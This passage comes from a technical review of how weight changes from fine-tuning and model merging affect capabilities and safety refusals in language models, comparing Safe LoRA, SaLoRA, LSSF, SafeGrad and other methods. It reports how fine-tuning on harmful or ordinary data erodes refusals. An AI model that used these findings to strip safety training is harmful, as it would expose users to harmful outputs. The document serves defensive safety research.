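Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, found a similar pattern. They merged each adapter repeatedly with randomly chosen others and measured how often the merged model kept what the adapter had taught. For adapters that each corrected one factual error in Llama-3.2-3B, the size of the update had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with this score. Among task adapters for Mistral-7B, size distinguished only the group that merged worst, whose updates had an average length of 1.15, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 in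 the other groups. Size may therefore help predict poor merging only for the largest updates.

The base model's existing knowledge was a better predictor, as adapters survived merging more often if the base model had been close to the right answer before training. In the single-fact experiments, the most robust adapters also kept their performance whatever they were merged with. If that holds generally, the outcome depends mainly on each update by itself, so comparing the signs of two updates can't explain much. Zhou and colleagues disagree because the relevant properties in their image models varied with the merging method and the partner. Both findings may be right for their own setting, since the experiments differ in many ways.

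### Sparse updates lower the conflict rate

Conflict rates are also hard to compare between training methods because, as with trimmed task vectors, updates that change fewer weights conflict less often by chance. If two unrelated updates each change a random share p of the weights, their conflict rate over the whole model is p²/2. That is 50 percent if every weight changes and 0.5 percent if 10 percent do.

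This matters for models trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward for its answers. If such training leaves many weights unchanged, its conflict rates will be low for that reason alone. McClendon's two AppWorld models were trained this way, and their signs agreed only at about chance level over the weights that both had changed. This result doesn't support the idea that reinforcement learning produces unusual agreement in sign, though one pair of models can't settle the question in general.

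How a study treats zeros can push the rate the other way. Cao and colleagues count weights at which two task vectors do not have the same sign. Taken literally, this definition includes weights that changed in only one model, so sparse updates could raise their sign change ratio. Wu and colleagues' "≤ 0" rule has the same effect. McClendon avoids both problems by counting only weights that changed in both models, but the result then describes a smaller and perhaps unusual part of the model.

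### Benchmarks without harmful requests

Nearly all of these studies measure accuracy on tasks, but the engineer with the mathematics model needs to know whether it still refuses harmful requests. Lee and colleagues average six benchmarks covering mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, common misconceptions and common sense. On these benchmarks, a model that learned mathematics and kept its other scores would count as harmless even if it had stopped refusing. Lee and colleagues say that they did not measure safety behaviour and that merged models need separate safety tests.

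Zhu and colleagues include adapters trained on safety data, but they measure how the first token's probabilities change, not whether the model complies with harmful requests. Even on ordinary code problems, differences in the interaction ratio did not clearly correspond to differences in performance. The difference between code with safety and code with mathematics was 4.1 points on one set of programming tests (95 percent interval −2.4 to 12.6) and about zero on another.

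Loss of refusals could relate to weight statistics differently from loss of accuracy. Collapse affects almost everything a model does, so a crude measure such as the total size of the weight changes could plausibly predict it. Refusals can weaken while a model remains fluent and capable, and after an update far too small to cause collapse. For example, Llama-2-7b-chat gave more harmful answers after fine-tuning on GSM8K but did not collapse. An engineer could infer from the size of that update that the model would probably still work, but not whether it would still refuse harmful requests.

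## Experiments that flip, shuffle or delete parts of a weight change

Correlations can't show whether the signs or sizes of weight changes cause anything, because signs and sizes also vary with the tasks, the training data and the length of training. A more direct test is to edit one weight change, keep everything else fixed and run the model again. Models still work after very large random edits of this kind, but much smaller edits can ruin them if the choice of entries depends on the loss.

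### Random deletion and one-bit deltas

The first such edits came from attempts to merge models or store them in less space. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) introduced DARE, which sets a random share p of the entries to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), so that each entry keeps its expected value. Even at p = 0.9, where the surviving entries become ten times as large, the model's internal embeddings of its input had an average cosine similarity above 0.95 with those from before the edit. Without the rescaling, results were usually worse, and the gap grew with p.

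*BitDelta* (2024) keeps all the signs and discards the individual sizes. It replaces the delta of each weight matrix by

α · sign(Δ),

where the single number α starts as the average absolute size of the entries and is then tuned until the outputs resemble those of the fine-tuned model. Scores on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, came within 1 to 2 points of the fine-tuned model's. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) gives each row or column its own scale. Its averages over five benchmarks were 70.2, 71.7 and 71.0 percent, compared with 69.3, 71.3 and 70.7 for the uncompressed models.

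BitDelta's success suggests that the signs contain most of what the model learned in fine-tuning, yet DARE works after deleting 90 percent of them. Both edited deltas still point partly in the original direction. If the entries are roughly Gaussian, the cosine with the original delta is about 0.80 for BitDelta and 0.32 for DARE.

### Changing the sizes and keeping the signs

In *On the Editability of Delta Parameters in Post-Trained Models*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026) edited deltas to find out which delta properties a model needs. They first changed only the sizes. In one experiment they raised every size to the power 0.5 or 1.5 and rescaled the result to the original mean. In another they shuffled the sizes among the weights. The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The cosines are estimates for Gaussian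 entries.

| Edit | Cosine with the original delta | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 75.5 | 62.2 |
| Sizes to the power 0.5 | 0.96 | 74.7 | 62.5 |
| Sizes to the power 1.5 | 0.98 | 75.4 | 62.0 |
| Half of the sizes shuffled | 0.82 | 73.0 | 62.8 |
| All sizes shuffled | 0.64 | 70.1 | 63.1 |

The power transforms hardly change the delta's direction, so one would expect them to have little effect. They are therefore weak evidence for Tang and colleagues' conclusion that the specific size of each entry has limited impact. Shuffling is a harder test, and it lowered the score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, by 5.4 points, about a fifth of the roughly 25 points the delta had added. The score on ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, didn't fall, but the delta had added no more than about six points there.

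Next, the researchers replaced the sizes with random draws from a normal or uniform distribution, or with a constant. With the same mean size, all three did almost equally well. When the researchers varied the mean between 0.1 and 3 times its original value, performance fell noticeably on either side of the original. They conclude that performance is most sensitive to the mean size.

Any edited delta is a multiple of the original plus a remainder perpendicular to it. If the signs stay and the new sizes are independent of the old ones, that multiple depends on the new sizes only through their mean, which is why the mean should matter and the shape of their distribution shouldn't. For Gaussian entries and an unchanged mean, the multiple is 0.64 for all three distributions. So the result may only mean that a model needs to move a certain distance along the original delta. It doesn't show that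 the size of a single entry indicates what the entry does.

### Flipping most of the signs

To flip signs, Tang and colleagues generalised DARE. They multiplied a random share p of the entries by k, and the others by

(1 − kp) / (1 − p),

which keeps the expected delta the same. DARE is the case k = 0, and k = −1 flips signs without changing sizes. Take p = 0.6 and k = −1. The other 40 percent of entries must grow by a factor of (1 + 0.6)/0.4 = 4, and the average is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 4 = −0.6 + 1.6 = 1, as required. An entry of 0.01 becomes −0.01 with probability 0.6 and 0.04 with probability 0.4.

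The edited delta has the same sign as the original at only 40 percent of weights, below the 50 percent expected for unrelated deltas. If the flips are independent of size, its squared length is 0.6 + 0.4 × 16 = 7 times the original's, and the cosine between the two is 1/√7, or about 0.38. The two deltas would look opposed if compared only by sign, although they are clearly related.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept a reasonable GSM8K score with up to about 60 percent of the signs in its weight change flipped. Tang and colleagues tried both k = −1 and k = −0.5, which also halves the flipped entries, but don't say which setting this figure is for. Sign agreement is 40 percent in either case, and with k = −0.5 the cosine between the edited and original weight changes is 0.48. A small CLIP model was even more robust, and lost almost no performance on several image tasks when 90 percent of its entries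 were fully flipped. The remaining tenth had to be multiplied by 19, which leaves a cosine of 0.16.

Suppose that 70 percent of the entries in the engineer's mathematics delta d conflict in sign with the safety vector s. Flipping the signs of a random 60 percent of d's entries and rescaling the rest would lower the conflict rate to 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 70 = 46 percent, but leave the expected dot product of d and s unchanged. If the model still behaves as before, the conflict rate can't be a measure of behaviour. The signs of real deltas may still be informative, because no ordinary training run would produce such a scrambled delta.

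### Editing intensity, and where performance breaks

The explanation that Tang and colleagues offer uses the second-order Taylor expansion from the section on mathematics, this time around the fine-tuned weights. Let e be the edited delta minus the original one. The loss changes by about

g·e + ½ eᵀCe,

where g is the gradient at the fine-tuned weights and C is an estimate of the curvature that never makes the second term negative. Each entry of e is zero on average, because of the rescaling, so the first term is zero on average too. In the second term, the interactions between different weights also average out. The variance of the first term and the expected value of the second are both proportional to

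I = (1 − k)² · p / (1 − p),

which the researchers call the editing intensity. It also equals the expected squared length of e divided by that of d, so the cosine between the edited and original deltas is about 1/√(1 + I).

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K accuracy hardly fell as long as the intensity I was at most 2. An engineer can therefore delete up to two thirds of the entries or flip up to a third with little loss. Full flips of 60 percent of the entries have an intensity of 6, so a "reasonable" score at that level includes some loss. The next table shows accuracy in percent on GSM8K problems of different difficulty.

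| Edit | Intensity | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88.8 | 78.4 | 58.6 |
| Delete 50 percent | 1 | 90.2 | 78.6 | 58.2 |
| Delete 90 percent | 9 | 85.4 | 66.1 | 46.6 |
| Flip and halve 90 percent | 20.25 | 33.3 | 13.2 | 4.3 |

Performance drops first on hard problems, and the kind of mistake changes as the edits get heavier. After light edits, the model mostly gets a single step wrong, while after heavy ones it more often misunderstands the whole problem or repeats itself endlessly. The intensity at which performance breaks down also depends on the model. At the highest intensity in the table, Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score fell only from 91.3 to 86.7 percent. Tang and colleagues call their explanation qualitative and warn that it may fail at high intensity. They did not test refusals, which could break down at a lower or higher intensity than arithmetic.

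### Small edits that follow the gradient

Random edits do little damage because their effects mostly cancel. The total of N independent random effects typically grows with √N, while the total of N equal effects in the same direction grows with N. For eight billion weights, the second total is about 90,000 times as large. When an edit selects entries by their effect on the loss, the effects no longer cancel this way.

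The same researchers had tested this before in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2024). They divided the entries of a delta into two groups, then multiplied one group by k and the other by the compensating factor. They formed the groups at random, by the sign of dᵢ, or by the sign of gᵢdᵢ, and tried six values of k between 0.5 and 1.5. GSM8K accuracy stayed between 74 and 77 percent when the groups were random or based on the sign of dᵢ. When they were based on the sign of gᵢdᵢ, accuracy was 26.8 percent at k = 0.9 and at most 0.15 percent at the other five values.

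If the two groups are about equal in size, k = 0.9 changes each entry by a tenth. No entry changes sign, and the cosine with the original delta is about 0.995. Neither a sign test nor a cosine would detect an edit that removed most of the model's mathematical ability.

When k is above 1, the edit enlarges the entries whose product with the gradient is negative and shrinks the others. The first-order term therefore predicts a lower loss, but the scores collapsed. Either the curvature term outweighed the first-order term, or a lower loss did not lead to more correct answers. So the true gradient, applied entry by entry, was a poor guide even to an edit of this modest size. The sign test uses the safety vector in place of the gradient and normally makes much larger edits, because it deletes whole entries.

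### Flipping the largest entries

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the finding that signs are dispensable. In their eleven (IA)³ models, Yadav and colleagues flipped the sign of each of the largest 20 or 30 percent of entries with some probability. Average performance fell steadily as that probability rose. Flipping the signs of the other entries had little effect.

The main difference is that they did not rescale, so even random full flips of 60 percent would leave an expected delta of −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 times the original, which moves the model slightly backwards. For Gaussian entries, the largest 20 percent hold about 65 percent of the squared length. Flipping all of them gives a sign conflict rate of 20 percent and a cosine of −0.30 with the original delta. Flipping all the others gives a conflict rate of 80 percent and a cosine of +0.30, so the edit with the lower conflict rate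 is the harmful one. (IA)³ also trains only a few vectors, which leaves fewer random errors to cancel out.

Random flips with rescaling show that a behaviour doesn't depend on any particular set of signs, as long as the edited delta still contains the original on average. Flipping the largest entries shows where most of the movement in the delta is. It doesn't show that large entries matter beyond their size, because flipping the top 20 percent makes an edit with nearly twice the squared length of flipping the rest.

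Yadav and colleagues also tested how much good signs could help a merge. They trained a single (IA)³ model on all eleven tasks at once and used its signs in place of the elected ones. The merged model's average rose from 66.4 to 72.0 percent, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1 and slightly above the separate models' 71.4. This is the best evidence in favour of signs, but the signs of a Gaussian vector have a cosine of 0.80 with the vector, so using the jointly trained model's signs gives the merge most of a solution that joint training had already found.

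Signs from joint training on only 32 examples per task helped much less, raising the average to 66.5 percent, or to 67.7 percent if that training started from the average of the separate models. Rinaldi and colleagues report a similar pattern for moving a task vector to a new model. When they knew the new model's own task vector, flipping the entries that disagreed with it generally worked even better than dropping them. In both cases the good signs came from a model that could already do the task, and an engineer who already had a model that did the mathematics and refused harmful requests would not need to repair one.

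### Deletions that seem to do nothing

A group of suspect entries may have contributed to the loss of refusals even if refusals do not recover when the engineer deletes it. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (Liao, Bao and Cao, 2026) shows why. The researchers fine-tuned the last six blocks of a CLIP model to recognise patterns in synthetic financial charts, which raised its accuracy from 13.6 to 98.5 percent. When they reset the changes to the attention layers' value and output matrices, accuracy stayed at 98.5 percent.

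When they instead kept those changes and reset all the others, the model scored 82.2 percent. The changes that had seemed unnecessary could produce 81 percent of the improvement by themselves. The feed-forward changes alone could produce 99 percent of it, so either group could largely replace the other. The first deletion also reduced the average margin by which the right answer outscored the best wrong one from 7.6 to 6.1, a loss that accuracy does not measure. Redundancy varies between tasks. On photographs of aircraft, deleting the value and output changes lowered accuracy by 6.1 points.

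Two groups of entries could each be enough to weaken refusals. Deleting only one group would then restore few refusals, so the engineer would have to delete both. It also helps to add only the suspect entries to the original chat model. If the model starts to comply with harmful requests, those entries can weaken refusals on their own, even if deleting them had little effect.

Liao and colleagues also kept random sets of changes, with as many weights in each layer as the value and output matrices have. On the charts, the random sets recovered about 56 percent of the improvement in the loss, compared with 75 percent for the value and output matrices. The random sets matched the matrices in number of weights but not in the length of the update, so part of the difference could come from length.

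### A repair and its norm-matched control

Lee and colleagues, who found that a score based mostly on size predicted merging collapse, also propose a repair called PRISM. It averages the models' updates, then subtracts a threshold from the absolute size of every entry, setting entries below the threshold to zero. In a layer with n entries, the threshold is σ√(2 ln n), where σ² is the layer's average variance between the models. For a hundred million entries this is about 6σ, which almost no entry exceeds, so PRISM also sets a minimum, always keeping the largest 0.1 percent of entries in each matrix. With the default settings, this minimum took effect in every layer, so PRISM selected entries by their size in the average and did not separately account for disagreement between the models.

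PRISM prevented collapse, but it also shrank the update to 2.2 percent of its length, which alone might have prevented the collapse. Lee and colleagues tested this with a norm-matched control that multiplied the whole average by 0.022. The table shows their results, in percent, for the merge of Qwen2.5-7B Math and Coder. "Full strength" means they added the whole edited average to the base model instead of half of it. The coding scores are for half strength.

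| Model | Length of update | Six benchmarks, half strength | Six benchmarks, full strength | HumanEval (coding) | MBPP (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 62.8 | 69.8 |
| Plain average | 100 | 49.5 | 28.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average shrunk evenly | 2.2 | 68.1 | 68.0 | 62.2 | 69.6 |
| PRISM | 2.2 | 67.8 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 71.2 |

On the six benchmarks, shrinking all entries equally did as well as PRISM at half strength and 3.2 points better at full strength, so avoiding the collapse did not require selecting entries. On coding, PRISM did better than both the control and the base model, so the entries it kept may hold some of the coding specialist's skill. This evidence is encouraging but uncertain, because PRISM's lead over the control on HumanEval was only six of 164 problems. On the MATH-500 test of competition mathematics, PRISM scored 30.2 percent, below the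 base model's 38.2 and the mathematics specialist's 53.6.

PRISM also uses a sign statistic to decide whether to repair a merge. If less than a tenth of the variance comes from opposite signs, it keeps the plain average. Two collapsed merges, Math with Finance and Coder with Coder-Instruct, fell below this threshold, so PRISM left them collapsed.

In some experiments, a targeted edit works better than a random edit of the same length. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) examines models that control robots from images and instructions. Subtracting a task vector reduced success on its own task to 0 percent and left a control task at 100 percent. A random edit of the same length reduced success on the target task by only about 25 percent, so the direction of the edit mattered. A rule for deleting entries should also be shown to outperform a random edit of the same length.

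A safety repair needs such a control too, and Wu and colleagues' random-removal ablation did not provide one. Suppose a rule deletes entries that hold half of the delta's squared length. The deleted part and the kept part are then each 71 percent as long as the original delta. Shrinking the whole delta to 71 percent matches the length of the kept part, but moves the model only 29 percent of the way back to the original chat model. Deleting random entries until half of the squared length is gone matches both lengths, so it is the fairer comparison for the engineer's rule.

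## Projecting updates to protect safety training

The sign and magnitude tests judge the entries of a weight change one at a time. A projection works with whole directions, each of which can combine millions of entries. It splits an update into the part inside a chosen set of directions and the part outside it, and keeps one of them. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors along the chosen directions, and Δ is the change to one weight matrix, the two parts are

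PΔ and (I − P)Δ, with P = UUᵀ.

Rotating the coordinates can change the sign test's results, but it doesn't change this split as long as the directions in U rotate with the weights.

In the earlier two-weight model, the safety loss depends only on the sum of the weights, so the safety direction is (1, 1)/√2. The harmless delta (0.3, −0.3), which the sign test wrongly flags, is perpendicular to that direction. Removing each delta's component along the safety direction therefore leaves this one unchanged and reduces the harmful deltas (0.4, 0.4) and (−0.4, −0.4) to zero. Keeping only that component deletes the harmless delta and preserves the two harmful ones. Researchers have proposed both kinds of projection to protect safety training.

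### Keeping the safety part, or removing it

Hsu, Lin and Yu (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, keep the safety part. Their method takes its directions from the difference between a chat model's aligned weights and those of its base version, from before alignment. It compares each layer's LoRA update with these directions. If the similarity is below a threshold, it replaces the update with its projection,

Δ ← PΔ,

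and otherwise it leaves the layer alone. Hsu and colleagues report that a model fine-tuned on purely malicious data stayed about as safe as the original. With a mixture of harmless and malicious data, the method reduced the harm and preserved performance on the task.

Other groups have had worse results with Safe LoRA. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, it restored almost all of the lost safety but greatly reduced the model's skill. In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) found that it kept too little safety and called it unstable because its performance depends on its settings. Different thresholds could explain both results, since a higher threshold makes the method project more layers.

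SaLoRA removes the safety part. The researchers run the original model on about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses and record each layer's outputs. U holds the 32 directions that account for most of these outputs. During fine-tuning, the layer computes

W′x + (I − UUᵀ)BAx,

where B and A are the trainable LoRA factors and W′ is the original matrix minus the adapter's starting contribution, so that the model starts out unchanged. The factor I − UUᵀ stays fixed. Whatever B and A learn, the adapter adds nothing along the 32 protected directions, for any input x. This guarantee holds only within one layer, though. Adapters in earlier layers change x, so the term W′x can still shift along the protected directions.

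Li and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that a moderation model judged unsafe, for rank-16 adapters.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 0.0 | 23.7 | 15.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 0.0 | 15.7 | 10.1 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4 | 11.7 | 8.5 | 2.9 |
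| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.8 | 82.5 | 63.0 | 31.7 |

A smaller update probably doesn't explain SaLoRA's advantage, since 32 random directions in a layer with 4,096 outputs would contain less than 1 percent of an update's squared length on average. SaLoRA also starts its adapters from the largest singular directions of the original weights, but PiSSA, another LoRA variant, does the same and left the smaller Llama-2 model with 31.7 percent unsafe answers. The protected directions themselves therefore seem to matter, but the test is somewhat easy because the harmful prompts that define them and the test prompts both come from AdvBench.

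SaLoRA did not reduce task performance overall. After fine-tuning Llama-2-chat-7B on commonsense reasoning at rank 32, it averaged 62.3 percent on eight tests, compared with 60.5 percent for plain LoRA, and 1.4 percent of its answers were unsafe, compared with 5.8 percent for LoRA. The whole performance gain came from one test, HellaSwag, where SaLoRA scored 47.6 percent and LoRA 31.1 percent. On the other seven, SaLoRA's average was slightly lower than LoRA's. SaLoRA did worse than LoRA when it used LoRA's usual starting values, so the projection seems to make learning harder, and SaLoRA's better starting values compensate.

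### Adding safety back

*LSSF* combines a projection with the safety vector s. Like SaLoRA, it takes its directions from layer outputs on harmful prompts with refusals, using 128 examples. It leaves the fine-tuned update alone and adds only the part of s that lies in those directions:

θ_new = θ₀ + d + αPs.

RESTA, by contrast, adds a multiple of the whole safety vector. The number of directions varies by layer. If σᵢ are the singular values of the layer's outputs and pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ², the method keeps the smallest number r of directions for which

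−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ over the first r directions

exceeds a chosen share of the sum over all directions. This spends more directions on layers whose outputs on harmful prompts are more varied.

The next table compares the two methods on news classification (AG's News) and question classification (Yahoo Answers). Each cell gives task accuracy, then the refusal rate on AdvBench, both in percent.

| Model and task | Fine-tuned | RESTA | LSSF |
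|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, news | 91 / 9 | 92 / 99 | 92 / 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions | 68 / 20 | 63 / 94 | 68 / 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, news | 86 / 4 | 69 / 51 | 85 / 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, questions | 63 / 4 | 25 / 33 | 64 / 100 |

LSSF produced strong results for both models. On medical questions, where fine-tuning changed all the weights, it raised the Llama model's refusal rate from 11 to 99 percent. The model's score for similarity to reference answers fell only from 0.44 to 0.42 with LSSF, while with RESTA the score was 0.18.

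*LSSF* concludes that the safety directions are stable during fine-tuning and separate from general ability. The best support comes from an experiment that gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further safety training on jailbreak prompts. This training raised refusals but lowered the model's score on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, from 68.3 to 20.0 percent. Adding only the projected part of the training's weight change gave the same refusal rates and a BBH score of 68.5 percent.

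A projected vector is shorter than the original, so some of the benefit could come from making a smaller edit. The same experiment compares projection with DARE, which preserves the expected update and so doesn't control for length. A better control would shrink the whole safety vector to the length of its projected part.

### Correcting the gradient at every step

SafeGrad acts on gradients during training, before they add up to a delta. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, address a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data, some of which may be malicious. At each step, the method computes the gradient g of the customer's task loss and the gradient a of a safety loss. If g·a is negative, a step that improves the task makes safety worse. The method then removes the opposing part,

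g′ = g − (g·a / ‖a‖²) a,

and otherwise it sets g′ = g. The model moves against g′ + ρa, where ρ is the weight of the safety loss.

For example, let g = (3, 1) and a = (−1, 1). The dot product is −2 and ‖a‖² is 2, so g′ = (3, 1) + (−1, 1) = (2, 2). This is perpendicular to a, so to first order it doesn't affect safety. But the first entries of g′ and a still have opposite signs, so a sign test would still flag that weight. If the gradients were the earlier four-weight vectors (1, 1, 1, 4) and (−1, −1, −1, 1), SafeGrad would change nothing, because their dot product is +1 despite three sign conflicts.

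Yi and colleagues measured the cosine between the two gradients as they increased the share of harmful examples. It fell from 0.02 with none to −0.05 with a quarter, −0.09 with half and −0.16 when all the data was harmful. Under the Gaussian formula, that fall would raise the sign conflict rate only from 49.4 to 55.1 percent.

The safety loss uses KL divergence to measure how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the original model's on 100 safety examples. The table shows percentages averaged over five mixtures with 5 to 25 percent harmful data.

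| Model and task | Unsafe answers, plain fine-tuning | Unsafe answers, SafeGrad | Task accuracy, plain fine-tuning | Task accuracy, SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, film review sentiment | 49.4 | 4.0 | 94.3 | 93.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B, GSM8K | 33.2 | 3.8 | 60.0 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, film review sentiment | 53.1 | 2.9 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, film review sentiment | 45.5 | 5.8 | 95.3 | 95.0 |

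It is unclear how much of this protection comes from the projection. At a cosine of −0.16, the removed part accounts for only about 2.6 percent of the gradient's squared length. The choice of safety loss also matters. With ten safety examples, the KL version gave 4.6 percent unsafe answers, while a version trained on refusal texts gave 31.5 percent. A run with the KL loss but no projection would separate the two effects, but the main results don't include one.

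The distinction matters to the engineer with the mathematics model because that training data contains nothing harmful. The cosine of 0.02 on harmless data suggests that the projection would do little on average, and the safety gradient ρa would have to provide most of the protection. In one comparison, the method also used 27.7 gigabyte-hours of GPU memory, compared with 7.3 for plain fine-tuning.

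### A test of the safety directions

A projection can separate skill from harm only if the chosen directions contain one and little of the other. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this with five models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B, and Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They derived candidate directions from two weight differences,

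Δ_A = W_aligned − W_base and Δ_S = W_safety-tuned − W_base.

The first difference includes everything alignment training taught the model, such as following instructions. To isolate safety better, the researchers produced the second difference by fine-tuning base models only on safe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions with safe and unsafe answers. They used singular value decomposition to find the k directions in which each difference is largest.

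Next, they fine-tuned the aligned or safety-tuned model on 20,000 mathematics examples or on 4,000 harmful answers. From each update, they made one model that kept only the part inside the top k directions and another that kept only the part outside them. Two controls also used k directions. One picked singular vectors of the same weight difference at random, and the other took its directions from a random matrix. The real directions and the controls kept about the same share of the update's squared length, so the comparison was close to norm-matched, which most of the earlier studies' comparisons were not.

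The table shows the results of keeping only the part of the update that lies in a quarter of the directions. The top directions come from Δ_A, and the random ones come from the random matrix. Mathematics is percentage accuracy on GSM8K after training on mathematics. Harm is a language model's rating of answers to AdvBench requests, from 1 (harmless) to 5, after training on harmful answers.

| Model | Result | Aligned model | Random quarter | Top quarter | Whole update |
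|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Mathematics | 13 | 17 | 21 | 36 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Harm | 2.80 | 3.05 | 3.29 | 4.07 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 47 | 50 | 53 | 61 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Harm | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.80 | 2.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Mathematics | 61 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Harm | 1.47 | 1.50 | 1.71 | 2.16 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Mathematics | 74 | 75 | 74 | 81 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Harm | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 2.12 |
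| Llama-2-7B | Mathematics | 20 | 23 | 24 | 30 |
| Llama-2-7B | Harm | 1.74 | 1.91 | 2.34 | 3.41 |

In the two smallest models, the top directions preserved more of both the useful and the harmful learning than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a large effect in these directions. In the three larger models, the top directions clearly preserved more of the harmful learning, but their advantage in mathematics was at most one point, within the measurement error. The evidence that the top directions amplify both kinds of learning equally is therefore weaker for the larger models than the overall conclusion suggests.

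This result casts doubt on Safe LoRA, which keeps the part of an update that lies in the directions found by subtracting the base model's weights from the aligned model's. In all five models, keeping that part left the model more harmful than keeping a random part of about the same size. Both were safer than the whole update, so a projection can appear to protect safety simply because it makes the update smaller. The experiment didn't test the published version of Safe LoRA, which projects only some layers.

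Small differences in these experiments are harder to interpret because the projection procedure itself, perhaps through rounding, probably weakens the updates somewhat. When the projection kept 99 percent of the directions, the larger Qwen model's mathematics score still fell from 81 to 77 percent with the top directions and to 76 with random ones. Removing 1 percent of the directions should not erase more than half of a seven-point gain.

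### Harmful and useful data together

An engineer may need to remove harm from an update that also contains a skill. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this by mixing 20 percent harmful data into the mathematics data and removing the part of the update inside the top directions. Harmfulness and mathematics performance both fell as they removed more. For these models, removing the supposed safety directions was worse than removing random ones, because it reduced mathematics performance faster and harmfulness at a similar rate.

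The accompanying tables are labelled as the opposite projection, but they probably show the effect of keeping only the part of the update that lies inside the top directions, because the scores rise with the number of directions. The Llama-2-7B results show no selectivity, since the top half of the directions and a random half both gave 25 percent in mathematics and a harm score of 2.15. The whole update gave 30 percent and 3.08, and the aligned model had started at 20 percent and 1.74. The Llama-3.2-1B results show slight selectivity, with the top half giving 25 percent and 3.05 and a random half giving 22 percent and 3.19.

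Several checks support the main result. Projection hardly changed the scores of the two Qwen models tested on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, so general damage doesn't explain the loss of harmful behaviour. Those models also rarely refused harmless requests. Projecting one layer at a time gave no clean separation in any of ten layers of the smallest Qwen model. The results held for a version of Llama-3.2-1B safety-trained on preferences between answers.

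The top directions of Δ_A and Δ_S might simply be the wrong ones, so the researchers also looked for a shared safety subspace elsewhere. They took the leading directions of two updates, as the columns of Q₁ and Q₂, and measured their overlap,

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions. The measure is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. Alignment training and harmful fine-tuning change safety in opposite ways, so one would expect them to overlap most if they both acted in a special safety subspace. They never did, in any layer of any model. For the aligned models, useful and harmful updates overlapped most. For the safety-tuned models, it was the useful and safety updates.

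A shared starting point may explain part of the first result. The useful and harmful updates both started from the aligned model, while the alignment update started from the base model. Training from the same weights can produce updates in similar directions, whatever the task. A shared starting point doesn't explain the second result, because the useful and safety updates there started from different weights.

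Ponkshe and colleagues made the same comparison for activations, the model's internal signals, which they recorded on 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics prompts. Overlapping subspaces don't establish their conclusion that safety is not linearly separable, because two sets of points can spread out in the same plane and still lie on opposite sides of a line. In SaLoRA's experiments, a linear classifier using the original model's activations could tell harmful prompts with refusals from harmless ones. Its accuracy fell by more than ten points in each layer after LoRA fine-tuning but hardly changed after SaLoRA.

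An appendix makes a narrower claim, that individual directions in the activations can control refusal in a particular model but do not form a stable subspace that holds only safety. This version fits the evidence much better.

### How curvature can undo a safe start

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how fine-tuning can drift into the safety directions even if an engineer has identified them correctly and the first gradient is perpendicular to them.

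Unrelated fine-tuning may affect safety even if safety depends on only a few directions out of billions, because fine-tuning updates aren't random and the gradient changes as the weights move. Random updates would hardly affect safety in that case, since in a model with n weights, a random update has on average only d/n of its squared length in a given set of d directions.

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the aligned weights and H its Hessian. Let F be the Fisher matrix for safe behaviour, which measures how strongly safety reacts to movement in each direction, and let P be the projection onto its d leading directions. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

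1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The d leading eigenvalues of F are at least λ, and the others add up to at most a small number ε.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The first gradient has almost no part in the sensitive directions: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The change in the gradient does have such a part: ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ, for some positive γ.

The argument treats gradient descent as continuous motion, with velocity −g. As the weights move, the gradient changes at the rate −Hg, so the velocity changes at the rate +Hg. After a short time t, the weights have moved by

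−tg + ½t²Hg,

plus terms of order t³. The first term is nearly perpendicular to the sensitive directions, by the second part of the condition. The second term has a component in those directions, by the third part. Weighted by F^½, the movement into the sensitive directions is therefore at least about ½γt², once this outgrows the small initial overlap. The original model is at its safest point by assumption, so the safety loss grows with the square of this movement:

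safety loss ≈ ½(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8.

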